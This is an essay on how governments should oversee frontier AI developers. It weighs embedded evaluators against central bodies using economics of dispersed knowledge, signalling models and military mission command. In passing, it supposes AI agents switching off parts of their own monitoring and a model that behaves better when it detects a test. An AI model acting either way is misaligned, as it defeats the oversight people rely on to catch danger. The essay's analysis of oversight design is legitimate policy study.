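# Local Observers and Central Synthesis in Government Oversight of Frontier AI

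## The question, the terms and the bodies involved

Government oversight of frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI models can do and how their developers handle the dangers, and deciding when to step in. Officials rarely see any of this for themselves. They learn some of it from people close to the developers, such as outside evaluators who work in a company's offices, and some from central bodies that gather reports from many places and judge them together. Armies, bank supervisors and safety agencies have long had to decide how far to rely on each kind of source. This became a practical problem for AI in 2026, when leading American companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them.

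A case from that year illustrates the choice. Between August and October, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In a public risk report that August, Anthropic had put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed with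 Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Suppose an official in a central office has reports from every large AI company, including METR's on Anthropic, but has never watched any of the companies at work. The official gets METR's verdict but little of what lay behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The official may, however, have figures from the rest of the industry that a team inside one company lacks. Such comparisons can matter a good deal, since Lorica notes that METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when the calculation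 includes models from other companies. If the evaluators know Anthropic far better than the official does, but the official may know more about the other companies, who should judge whether the warning is real, and who should act if it is?

### Terms

*Frontier AI* covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Because the set changes with every major release, lawmakers tend to define it by a stand-in, such as the computing power used in training.

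A *local observer* is a person or office with a direct, continuing view of one company or one field of use, regardless of who pays them. The definition covers a nonprofit's researcher inside an AI company and a medical regulator who follows, month after month, how hospitals use AI. The hardest condition to meet is that the view be continuing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by the nonprofit at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets the terms for a four-month stay by six staff of Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Both pilots are longer than a visit but shorter than a permanent posting.

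In *central synthesis*, a central body combines reports from many sources into one assessment without observing first-hand what they describe. This is hard because the assessment can only be as good as the reports, and the body has limited means of telling whether a report contains little because the observer missed something or because little happened at the company.

*State oversight* means oversight by governments at any level, not only by US states such as California and New York.

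### Three tasks

Oversight involves collecting information, combining it and deciding what to do about it. People who argue over whether oversight should be "centralised" often have different tasks in mind, and the answer for one does not settle the answer for the others.

An evaluator who reads training records inside a company collects information locally. An office that sends the same test or questionnaire to every developer collects it centrally, and gets comparable answers but misses whatever it did not think to ask. Combining information can also happen at either level. The evaluator can weigh interviews against test results to reach a view of that one company, or a central office can compare the views of many evaluators. A government could in principle let the person on site decide to halt a training run, or it could reserve that decision for a minister or a commission that acts on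 a written file.

With two options for each task, there are eight possible arrangements, and several of the mixed ones are familiar. Weather services collect readings at thousands of local stations and combine them in a central forecast, but somebody local usually decides whether to close a beach. In bank supervision, by contrast, the same officials collect information and have at least some power to act on it. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by the AI governance researcher Peter Wills, describes how bank supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and can require changes when they see something worrying. Wills calls this approach *supervision*, meaning that officials hold both the power to demand information and discretion over how to use what they learn.

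One organisation can also perform more than one of the tasks. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that developers use in-house. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR collected evidence at all four companies and combined the results. This is a halfway case rather than central synthesis in the strict sense, because METR had seen the evidence itself. METR did not perform the third task, because it had no power to order anyone to act.

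Separating the tasks also resolves some apparent disagreements. Apollo Research's call for evaluators to have the same access as employees is about collecting. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American standards body that would test models for up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of sale in the United States. His proposal is largely about who sets the tests and who decides, so a government could accept both without contradiction.

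### Who does what in December 2026

The observers with the closest view of AI companies are *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited them in, though no law required it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR has had employee-like access there since October. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their more limited terms.

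*Auditors* check a company's practices and statements against a standard. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. It is not obvious what standard these auditors will use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

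The American and British testing bodies are part of government but depend on AI companies' consent to test their models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described those agreements in May, when the centre still had an earlier name. CAISSI is a small office with no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with a much larger budget. The British government set it up without statutory powers, so it examines the models that companies agree to share.

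*Sector regulators*, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices or national bank supervisors, have legal powers to compel firms in their own field to answer questions and change their conduct. They encounter frontier AI when a hospital or bank uses it, and most have no authority over the company that trained the model.

*US state offices* deal directly with developers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. It also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. These laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

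The *EU AI Office* has the strongest powers over developers of any body described here. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

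*International scientific panels* combine mostly published research into assessments for governments. Companies do not have to give them any information. The main panels are the expert group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and a 40-member panel that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025.

Overseers rarely have both close access to an AI company and power over it. The people who can read training logs inside a company are there at its invitation, and the officials who can fine it work mostly from documents it wrote. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of them former US government AI officials, write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an overseer without guaranteed access can evaluate only what the company lets it see. Wills proposes a law that would forbid developers to do certain things,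 such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Government officials would then have a legal right to see what insiders see.

### The case for each side

The best argument for local observers is that much of what matters happens before there is anything to send to a central office. Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught recent incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious dangers may come from models that a company uses internally long before the public hears of them. Others depend more on a model's surroundings than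 on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Test scores do not contain that information, but an observer who sits near the staff concerned can learn it in time to act on it.

Apollo Research offers embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument does not depend on trusting Apollo, because a tester who arrives at the end of development cannot observe the earlier stages. It is still unclear how much an evaluator notices in practice, and how much of that anyone else gets to read. The redactions in the METR case are discouraging on the second point.

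The argument for a central body is that it can see patterns no single observer can. Suppose an AI agent at each of five companies once switches off part of its own monitoring. Each company's evaluator sees one strange event and would reasonably guess it was a bug. An official with all five reports sees the same failure in models that were trained separately, so a bug in one company's software no longer looks like a good explanation. The official can only draw this inference if all five evaluators thought the event worth reporting and described it in similar enough terms for someone to notice the match. Neither is assured while the field lacks settled methods of measurement, a problem that Cotra stresses, as do Nguyen and colleagues.

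Defenders of the centre also say that it is harder to capture. *Capture* is an overseer's drift towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees, usually without bribery. An embedded evaluator socialises with the people under evaluation, needs the company's goodwill to keep the access, and may one day want a job there. An official who deals with ten companies from a distance depends less on any one of them. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

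This seems right, but an overseer's independence depends on more than distance from the companies. The body Hassabis has in mind would follow the model of FINRA, the American brokerage regulator funded by the industry it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of evaluators to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Wills, who favours supervision by government, concedes that officials can grow too deferential when the industry pays far better salaries than the state. A central body also concentrates the damage, because a central body captured by the industry can misjudge every company at once, whereas the government loses its view of only one company if an embedded team becomes too lenient.

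## What is lost when local knowledge is reported upward

People who want overseers close to AI companies often rely, knowingly or not, on an old argument against central planning. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever get that information. Most of his argument, though not its ending, also applies to AI oversight.

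### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek argued that no single mind ever receives all the facts about resources, production techniques and people's wants. If a planner had them all, the rest would be calculation. Instead, a great many people separately hold fragments of this knowledge, which are incomplete and often contradictory.

Some dispersed knowledge can be passed to a central body. Hayek grants that a group of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. But people also know about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A foreman knows that a machine is standing idle, and a shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Such knowledge can be as useful to society as a better technique, but the shipper's may be worth nothing after the steamer leaves.

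If conditions didn't change, a planning board could gather facts slowly and plan once. Hayek thought economists underestimated change because they looked at totals, which change little. The totals are steady because managers adjust every day, for example by turning to another supplier when one fails to deliver. A regulator could make the same mistake about an AI company that reports no serious incidents for a year only because two engineers keep catching problems by hand.

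Statistics add to this loss, because producing a total means counting things as the same even when they differ in place, quality and other details. A decision may depend on one of those details. Hayek concludes that knowledge of these details cannot reach a central authority in statistical form, so the planner has to find some way of leaving the decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

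How far this applies to frontier AI depends on what an overseer needs to know. Some of it is general knowledge, such as how to test whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a national institute may well have more of that than any one company. Some of it is knowledge of time and place, such as whether a company ran the test on the version it put into use last Tuesday.

### What words and categories leave out

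The shipper could have told a planner about the half-empty steamer if the planner had asked in time. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to knowledge that people cannot put into words even when asked. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and such knowledge is usually called *tacit knowledge*.

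According to Gogoll's *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), software development involves a lot of tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words. A programmer may know how to work with a piece of code without being able to explain how it behaves. Gogoll cites studies of technical teams in which such knowledge spread through conversation and shared work instead of documents. An evaluator who spends months among a company's staff can presumably pick up some of it, but then has the same trouble writing it down for a central office.

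In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott studied what happens when officials do get things written down. His subject was *legibility*, the standard names, maps and measures that let an outside official make sense of an unfamiliar place. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) summarises the argument and gives the example of a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so residents can tell from the name where the road goes. On state maps it is Route 77. The number drops that information, but an ambulance driver sent to an accident needs the number, because several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own.

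Standard categories therefore bring gains as well as losses. Scott objects to what happens when officials begin to manage by them. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony counted only the timber that the crown could sell, and ignored the fodder, fruit, medicines and kindling that local people took from the same woods. Then they planted forests to suit the count, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. The new forests yielded timber steadily and cheaply for nearly a century, so an inspector who reviewed the policy after fifty years would have found nothing wrong in the figures. Growth later fell steeply, because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had destroyed what rebuilt the soil.

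People also change their behavior in response to how they are measured. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which let an assessor judge a house's size from outside, and peasants responded by building homes with as few openings as possible. Scott says the damage to their health lasted more than a century. The computing thresholds in AI laws are a similar shortcut. They are fairly easy to check, but they give a developer near the threshold a reason to look for model improvements that do not count towards the computing total.

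Levy (2010) observes that the officials Scott describes are less helpless than Hayek's planner, because they change the world to make it easier to know and often learn much of what they need. AI regulators could do the same by making every developer keep the same logs and sort incidents into the same categories, but they would lose some local meaning. The economist Brad DeLong offered a good reason to accept such a loss when he replied to Scott in Cato Unbound that a state cannot protect people from disorder in places it cannot see.

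### Inspectors have no price system

Hayek also argued that the man on the spot cannot fit his decisions to the rest of the economy if he knows only local facts. His solution was prices. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of firms use less tin, although hardly any of them know why. They get the one fact they need in a form they can act on, and nobody has to work out who ought to be told.

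Overseers have no equivalent of prices. If an evaluator at one AI company discovers that a model behaves better when it detects a test, no price change alerts the other companies. Their evaluators learn of it only if somebody tells them, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid that. Gogoll reaches much the same conclusion about knowledge inside firms. Hayek's points about dispersed knowledge and rapid change apply there too, but firms have only crude substitutes for prices, such as budgets and performance targets. Gogoll finds no substitute that signals ethical problems. For example, a programmer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion. This may break a promise to the users, but it produces no signal that a manager would notice until the harm is done.

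*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts Lange's answer to the planners' difficulty, which was for the board to set prices by trial and error and revise them whenever a shortage or surplus appeared. Trial and error does not solve the problem for oversight either, because a safety threshold that is too lax may have no visible effect for years before it leads to an accident, whereas a price that is too low soon produces a queue.

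Hayek's argument shows that a central office will lack important knowledge, but not that local observers would act well together without one. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who hold that even in markets the advantages of decentralised adjustment depend on institutions, competition and the type of knowledge involved.

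The embedded evaluator is also probably not Hayek's "man on the spot". Hayek's shipper uses private knowledge in a private business and need not explain it to anyone. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an engineer. The evaluator has to get the knowledge from the engineer, much as a distant official would, though with better access. Scott warns in Cato Unbound that an outsider who depends on a "local tracker" and has no other way to find the path is open to manipulation by the tracker. An evaluator who learns about a company mainly from two friendly managers is in that position, even when working in the next room.

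### Two conclusions for AI policy

Some opponents of AI regulation take the knowledge problem to mean that governments should stay out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* rejects the dispute over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, arguing that neither knows enough to determine what AI should become. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a more careful case, arguing that to write a good law on self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, the local roads and weather, and how people in each community drive and how much risk they will accept. Legislators cannot learn all that, so they enact guesses that are hard to repeal. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and civil wrongs, which courts apply to new facts one case at a time.

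This is a good argument against detailed rules on how people may use AI, but a much weaker one against overseeing developers. An inspector doesn't need to know what AI should become, or how much risk people are willing to take, to ask whether a company's monitoring covers all of its AI agents. Courts do get local knowledge, because the parties bring it to them, but usually only after somebody has been harmed, which is too late if the first case could be a catastrophe.

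The knowledge problem also exists inside companies. Scott extends his criticism of states to large firms, which simplify at least as ruthlessly because their simplifications must be profitable. Gogoll describes how programmers' knowledge fails to reach their own managers. A chief executive who approves a safety report about thousands of people's work is a kind of central planner, so a government that leaves safety to the companies still relies on people who read summaries.

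Others conclude that governments should pass authority to whoever has the knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that professional bodies should govern the use of AI in cancer medicine, because oncologists learn what a tool does by using it, and a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. The essay makes an exception for the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and for thresholds of dangerous capability, because these require states to coordinate. Its model for governance is the irrigation system of eastern Spain, where local associations of farmers divide the water within each canal and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities.

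This exception covers much of what governments worry about in frontier AI, namely model security and dangerous capabilities. This argument for delegation looks convincing for hospitals and banks that use AI, but far less so for the companies that train it.

Gogoll doubts that even plentiful local knowledge is enough, because people can have the facts and miss their ethical importance. A programmer who adds detailed logs to track down bugs sees a sensible engineering choice, and may never consider that the logs also record users' behaviour. Being told to report anything ethically important does not help someone who cannot recognise it. Experience may not solve the problem, because it can deepen the habit of seeing every decision in engineering terms, though Gogoll presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing. When programmers do see the danger, colleagues may discount the warning because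 it falls outside the programmers' recognised expertise.

### Hard and soft information

Research on banking describes more exactly what reports lose. Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, compared small firms under a single manager with large hierarchies and found that each suits a different kind of information. In this model, *soft information* is information that only the person who produced it can verify. In an earlier version, Stein (2000) gave the example of a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can write this down, but superiors cannot check it. A mortgage application relies on *hard information*, such as the income on the borrower's tax returns, which anyone at head office can read.

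José María Liberti and Mitchell Petersen use a broader definition in their 2019 review, *Information: Hard and Soft*. Hard information consists of numbers that are easy to store and send, and that mean the same thing whoever collected them. Soft information loses much of its meaning when it is reduced to such numbers. Most information falls between the two, and by this definition some numbers are softer than they look. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has a wide range, and an official who received a single figure from that range, without the reasoning, would know less than the figure suggests.

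Suppose a regulator's form asks an AI company whether a person reviews every alert from the system that monitors its AI agents, and how quickly. The company truthfully answers that staff review all of them, typically within an hour. An evaluator who sits near the reviewers has noticed that, since a launch date moved forward, they close most alerts after reading the first line. The one engineer who used to open the full record has moved to another team, and the others now make jokes about the alerts. None of this contradicts the company's answer. A later version of the form could ask for the average time spent on each alert, which would turn part of the observation into hard information, but somebody has to notice the problem before anyone knows to ask.

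Reporting upward can also change what observers try to find out. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who spends months learning about local businesses but cannot prove the findings to head office, which moves the money to Tulsa. An officer who expects this will do less research. Officers do more research when the information is hard, meaning they can document it, because a well-documented case wins their branch more money. Stein concludes that hierarchies will produce too much report-writing and too little soft information, the kind that officers cannot prove to their superiors. The theory fits what researchers have observed after bank mergers, when the enlarged banks cut their lending to small businesses, including loans that would on average have been profitable.

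An evaluator whose central office acts only on what it can verify has a similar reason to count alerts instead of listening to the reviewers. The parallel is loose, because Stein's managers want bigger budgets and an evaluator may simply want to be right. Even so, a central office that receives a report with little detail cannot assume that anyone further down has the missing knowledge.

### Whether AI can carry local knowledge to the centre

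Hayek wrote when head offices worked with paper and telephones. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens his conclusion. They place a 2023 article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, *Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?*, among earlier work in the same spirit. AI makes old records searchable and finds patterns that no person would. It can also learn tacit skills from the traces that experts leave, such as transcripts and eye movements. A head office can then copy, at almost no cost, skills that the experts could never have explained.

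In their mathematical model, Hayek is right for as long as local knowledge cannot leave the local manager. Once it can, the result depends on how much head office can take in. Suppose there are N local managers and head office can follow K of them. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that effort's value that the manager could achieve alone. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

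λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and an α of one half, a head office needs a λ of about 1.6 if it can follow all ten, and about 8 if it can follow only two. AI raises K, the number of managers the head office can follow, and so lowers the λ it needs.

The evidence so far comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market has grown from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. That is consistent with their theory, but large retailers have grown for other reasons too. Retail also differs from AI safety in that a bad decision about cookies affects sales the same day, while the effects of a bad decision about AI safety are rarely visible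 that soon.

AI companies may nonetheless be easier for a machine to observe than shops, because much of their work already exists as code, chat messages and records of training runs. In the hypothetical case of the alerts, a model with access to the company's records might detect the hurried reviews before the evaluator did and report them to a central office within the hour. Models have also improved a great deal since the chapter appeared. The case for local observers should not depend on machines being unable to make sense of what people write down.

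A company may withhold knowledge it could send, as the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic showed. A deeper objection is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Dickinson gives the example of choosing fire insurance for a new house. Until the moment of decision, nobody, including the owner, knew how much cover was right for that house and that owner, so no amount of data or computing power could have supplied the answer. The Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about oncologists. In an AI company, an evaluator might ask what would happen if a serious alert arrived on a public holiday. The staff do not know, and no record contains the answer, until they run a drill and a phone rings in an empty office.

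This objection seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Dickinson draws. Once somebody has run the drill, the result is easy to send to a central office. Somebody has to be on site to ask the question, but somebody else can decide what to do about the answer. An AI agent could run some of the drills if the company gave it the necessary access.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people may keep an advantage over AI in rare situations, where there is little data to learn from, though they expect the advantage to shrink. The accidents that overseers fear most are rare or have never happened. Machine observation can also change how staff behave, much as the window tax led French peasants to build houses with fewer windows. If staff know that a model reads their messages on a regulator's behalf, they may hold awkward conversations elsewhere, and the central office would then receive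 every message but learn less from them.

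## When the observer on the spot should decide

If reports lose much of what an observer knows, a central office can let the observer decide, which is called *delegation*. The decision is then better informed, but the person making it may not want quite what the office wants. Economists have worked out fairly exactly when delegation is worth that risk, and armies have practised it since the nineteenth century. Economic theory and military experience both give good reasons to delegate more than most superiors would like, but those reasons depend on assumptions about the subordinate that often don't hold for an AI company.

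### What an unverifiable report is worth

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker and has different aims. To apply its model to oversight, suppose an evaluator at an AI company knows how serious a safety problem is on a scale from 0 to 1. The central office knows only that every value is equally likely, and it cannot check what the evaluator reports. The office wants a response exactly as strong as the problem. The evaluator wants one that is weaker by some amount *b*, perhaps because of capture or from having seen how hard a strong response is on the staff. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the response they get and the one they want.

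Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the office believed every number it received, the evaluator would report a problem of 0.8 as 0.7. The office would learn to add 0.1, the evaluator would start subtracting more, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that such a report can reveal only which band the fact lies in. Here the evaluator can credibly report only whether the problem is below or above 0.7. The office responds with the middle of the reported band, 0.35 or 0.85. An evaluator who sees a problem of exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both. The evaluator prefers the weaker response for smaller problems and the stronger one for larger problems, and so never gains by naming the wrong band.

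The two bands differ in width, which affects how far the office should trust a lenient observer. If the observer raises an alarm, the problem falls in a narrow range near the top of the scale, but if the observer is reassuring, it could be anywhere from trivial to rather serious.

In general, neighbouring bands differ in width by 4*b*, which limits how many can fit. The largest possible number of bands, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)*b* is below 1. The office's average loss is then

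1/(12N²) + *b*²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the office would lose with N equal bands, and the second is the extra loss from the bands being unequal. If the office delegates instead, every response is too weak by *b*, so the loss is *b*².

| Gap in aims (*b*) | Bands in the report (N) | Loss if the office decides | Loss if the evaluator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
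| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

If *b* is 0.1, the office should delegate, which cuts its loss by about two thirds. At 0.3, the report has only one band and so contains no information, and the office does slightly better by ignoring the evaluator and always responding with 0.5 than by delegating. These two options give equal losses when *b* is about 0.29. Whenever the report has two or more bands, the second term of the formula is at least *b*², so delegating is better. In this example, then, the office should let the evaluator decide whenever the evaluator's report would contain information.

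Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a more general conclusion: a superior should delegate a decision rather than ask for a report, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. If the office already knew from other companies' data that the problem lay between 0.4 and 0.6, it could respond with 0.5 and lose only about 0.003 on average. It should then keep the decision rather than delegate it, even to an evaluator whose *b* is 0.1. A central body that can compare many companies therefore has less reason to delegate than one that knows only what its observers send.

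Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because subordinates who expect a veto propose what the superior will accept, so the superior must again guess what they know. In some cases, the superior does best to give the decision to an intermediary whose aims lie between the superior's and the subordinate's.

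This analysis is hard to apply because a real office does not know *b*. If it delegates believing that *b* is 0.1 and the true figure is 0.4, it loses 0.16 on average, almost twice the loss from deciding alone. The loss from delegating grows with the square of the evaluator's bias, while the loss from deciding alone does not change. An office that suspects capture but cannot measure it therefore has a reason to be cautious about delegating that the table does not show.

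### When the office can check

The answer changes if the evaluator can prove its claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with one that the economists Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the same lenient evaluator has a monitoring log that shows exactly how serious the problem is, and the office knows that the log exists. If the evaluator doesn't send it, the office can assume the worst and respond with 1. An evaluator whose log shows 0.9 or 0.5 would rather send it than face that response. The same is true for any value below 1, so the office can infer that the value is 1 if no log arrives. The office therefore learns how serious the problem is either way and loses nothing by deciding for itself, while delegation would still result in a loss of *b*².

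An office can treat missing evidence as a sign of bad news only if it knows that the evaluator has the evidence and is free to send it. If a company can remove material for its own reasons, the missing material may only be a trade secret. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence therefore did more harm than the loss of the missing pages alone.

As a rough rule, a central office can decide matters that depend on logs and test results, provided it actually receives them. Matters that depend on soft information, such as whether a safety team still takes its alerts seriously, are better left to somebody on site, or at least to somebody who gives the evaluator's opinion a lot of weight.

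### Effort and coordination

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the evaluator already knows the facts. In practice, someone has to find them, and people have less reason to look if they might be overruled. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a theory on this point in 1997. They distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which belongs to whoever has the information. A minister who signs whatever an inspector drafts has only formal authority. A superior who delegates loses some control but gives the subordinate a stronger reason to investigate.

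Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a central office finds the right response to a problem on its own 20 percent of the time. Its evaluator finds a workable response 40 percent of the time if the office can overrule it, and 70 percent if the office cannot. The evaluator's choice also suits the office in 80 percent of cases. If the office keeps the decision, it gets what it wants about 46 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8). If it delegates, it gets what it wants 62 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the evaluator's choice suits the office in only 30 percent of cases, keeping the decision is slightly better, at about 30 percent against 27.

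Aghion and Tirole noted that an overloaded superior may unintentionally encourage initiative, because subordinates know that nobody has time to overrule them. This may help a testing office with few staff, but it may also encourage subordinates with bad judgment to act on it.

Formal authority can also matter less than it seems. Deimen and Szalay modelled an adviser who honestly passes on conclusions but not the observations behind them. The decision-maker accepts the advice, and the outcome is the same as if the adviser had been given the decision. An official who receives an evaluator's verdict without the evidence may likewise be delegating the decision without having chosen to.

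The need for coordination is the usual argument for keeping decisions at the centre, but it does not always justify doing so. If five companies' evaluators each set their own limit on what AI agents may do unsupervised, the limits will differ, and companies will complain with some justification. Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek modelled this kind of problem in 2008 as a firm whose two divisions must suit local conditions and also fit together. They found that a greater need to fit together makes managers franker with each other when they decide for themselves, but less frank when head office decides, because each manager exaggerates local needs to get a more favourable compromise. Decentralised decisions can therefore be better however much the divisions depend on each other, provided the managers care enough about the firm as a whole.

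Deimen (2023) added that central decisions are often best when the two divisions matter about equally. When one matters much more, it can be better to let that division decide. Sometimes the better-informed division should decide even though less is at stake there. These findings don't help evaluators whose confidentiality agreements keep them from talking to each other.

### Mission command

Armies faced these problems long before economists described them. After Napoleon routed the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst, and later Helmuth von Moltke, looked for a way to command large armies over long distances. According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), they realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond better if they could act on what they knew. Their solution was *Auftragstaktik*,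 roughly "mission tactics". A superior set a goal and a time limit and supplied the resources. Subordinates decided how to reach the goal and had to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888, after wars against Denmark, Austria and France.

In *mission command*, the modern version, the commander states the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The American manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

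*Commander's intent* is a short statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should be at the end. According to the manual, it should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The manual's example is an exchange of letters from April 1864, during the American Civil War. Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the plan of campaign to Sherman, but asked him to submit it. Sherman replied within a week with a plan, and spelled out a point that Grant had only implied, that constant pressure would stop Johnston from sending troops to help elsewhere. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman had understood him. In the economists' terms, a good statement of intent reduces *b*. A reply like Sherman's also reduces it, by exposing any remaining gap before the fighting starts.

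The manual also covers when subordinates should act without asking. If they have time, they should report the new situation and propose a response. If they cannot reach the commander, or would miss the opportunity by waiting, they should depart from their orders. If in doubt, they should act, as long as the action fits the commander's intent. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their landing zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions were nearby instead of trying to regroup, and some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. This is one of the manual's success stories, but scattered units in other battles may have achieved nothing.

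Under mission command, the degree of control varies with the operation. Commanders tightly control an air assault or a river crossing because many units must act together in a short time, but they leave far more to the officers in front during a pursuit. They also have to weigh the level of risk, any legal or ethical ambiguity, and how well trained and trusted their people are. They can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do.

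Building trust is harder than giving orders. According to the manual, trust grows slowly out of shared experience, and soldiers have to practise making decisions in training, under commanders who accept their honest mistakes. In *Transforming Command* (2011), the military scholar Eitan Shamir compared how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command and found a persistent gap between doctrine and practice. Shamir traced much of the gap to each army's habits, which a new manual did little to change.

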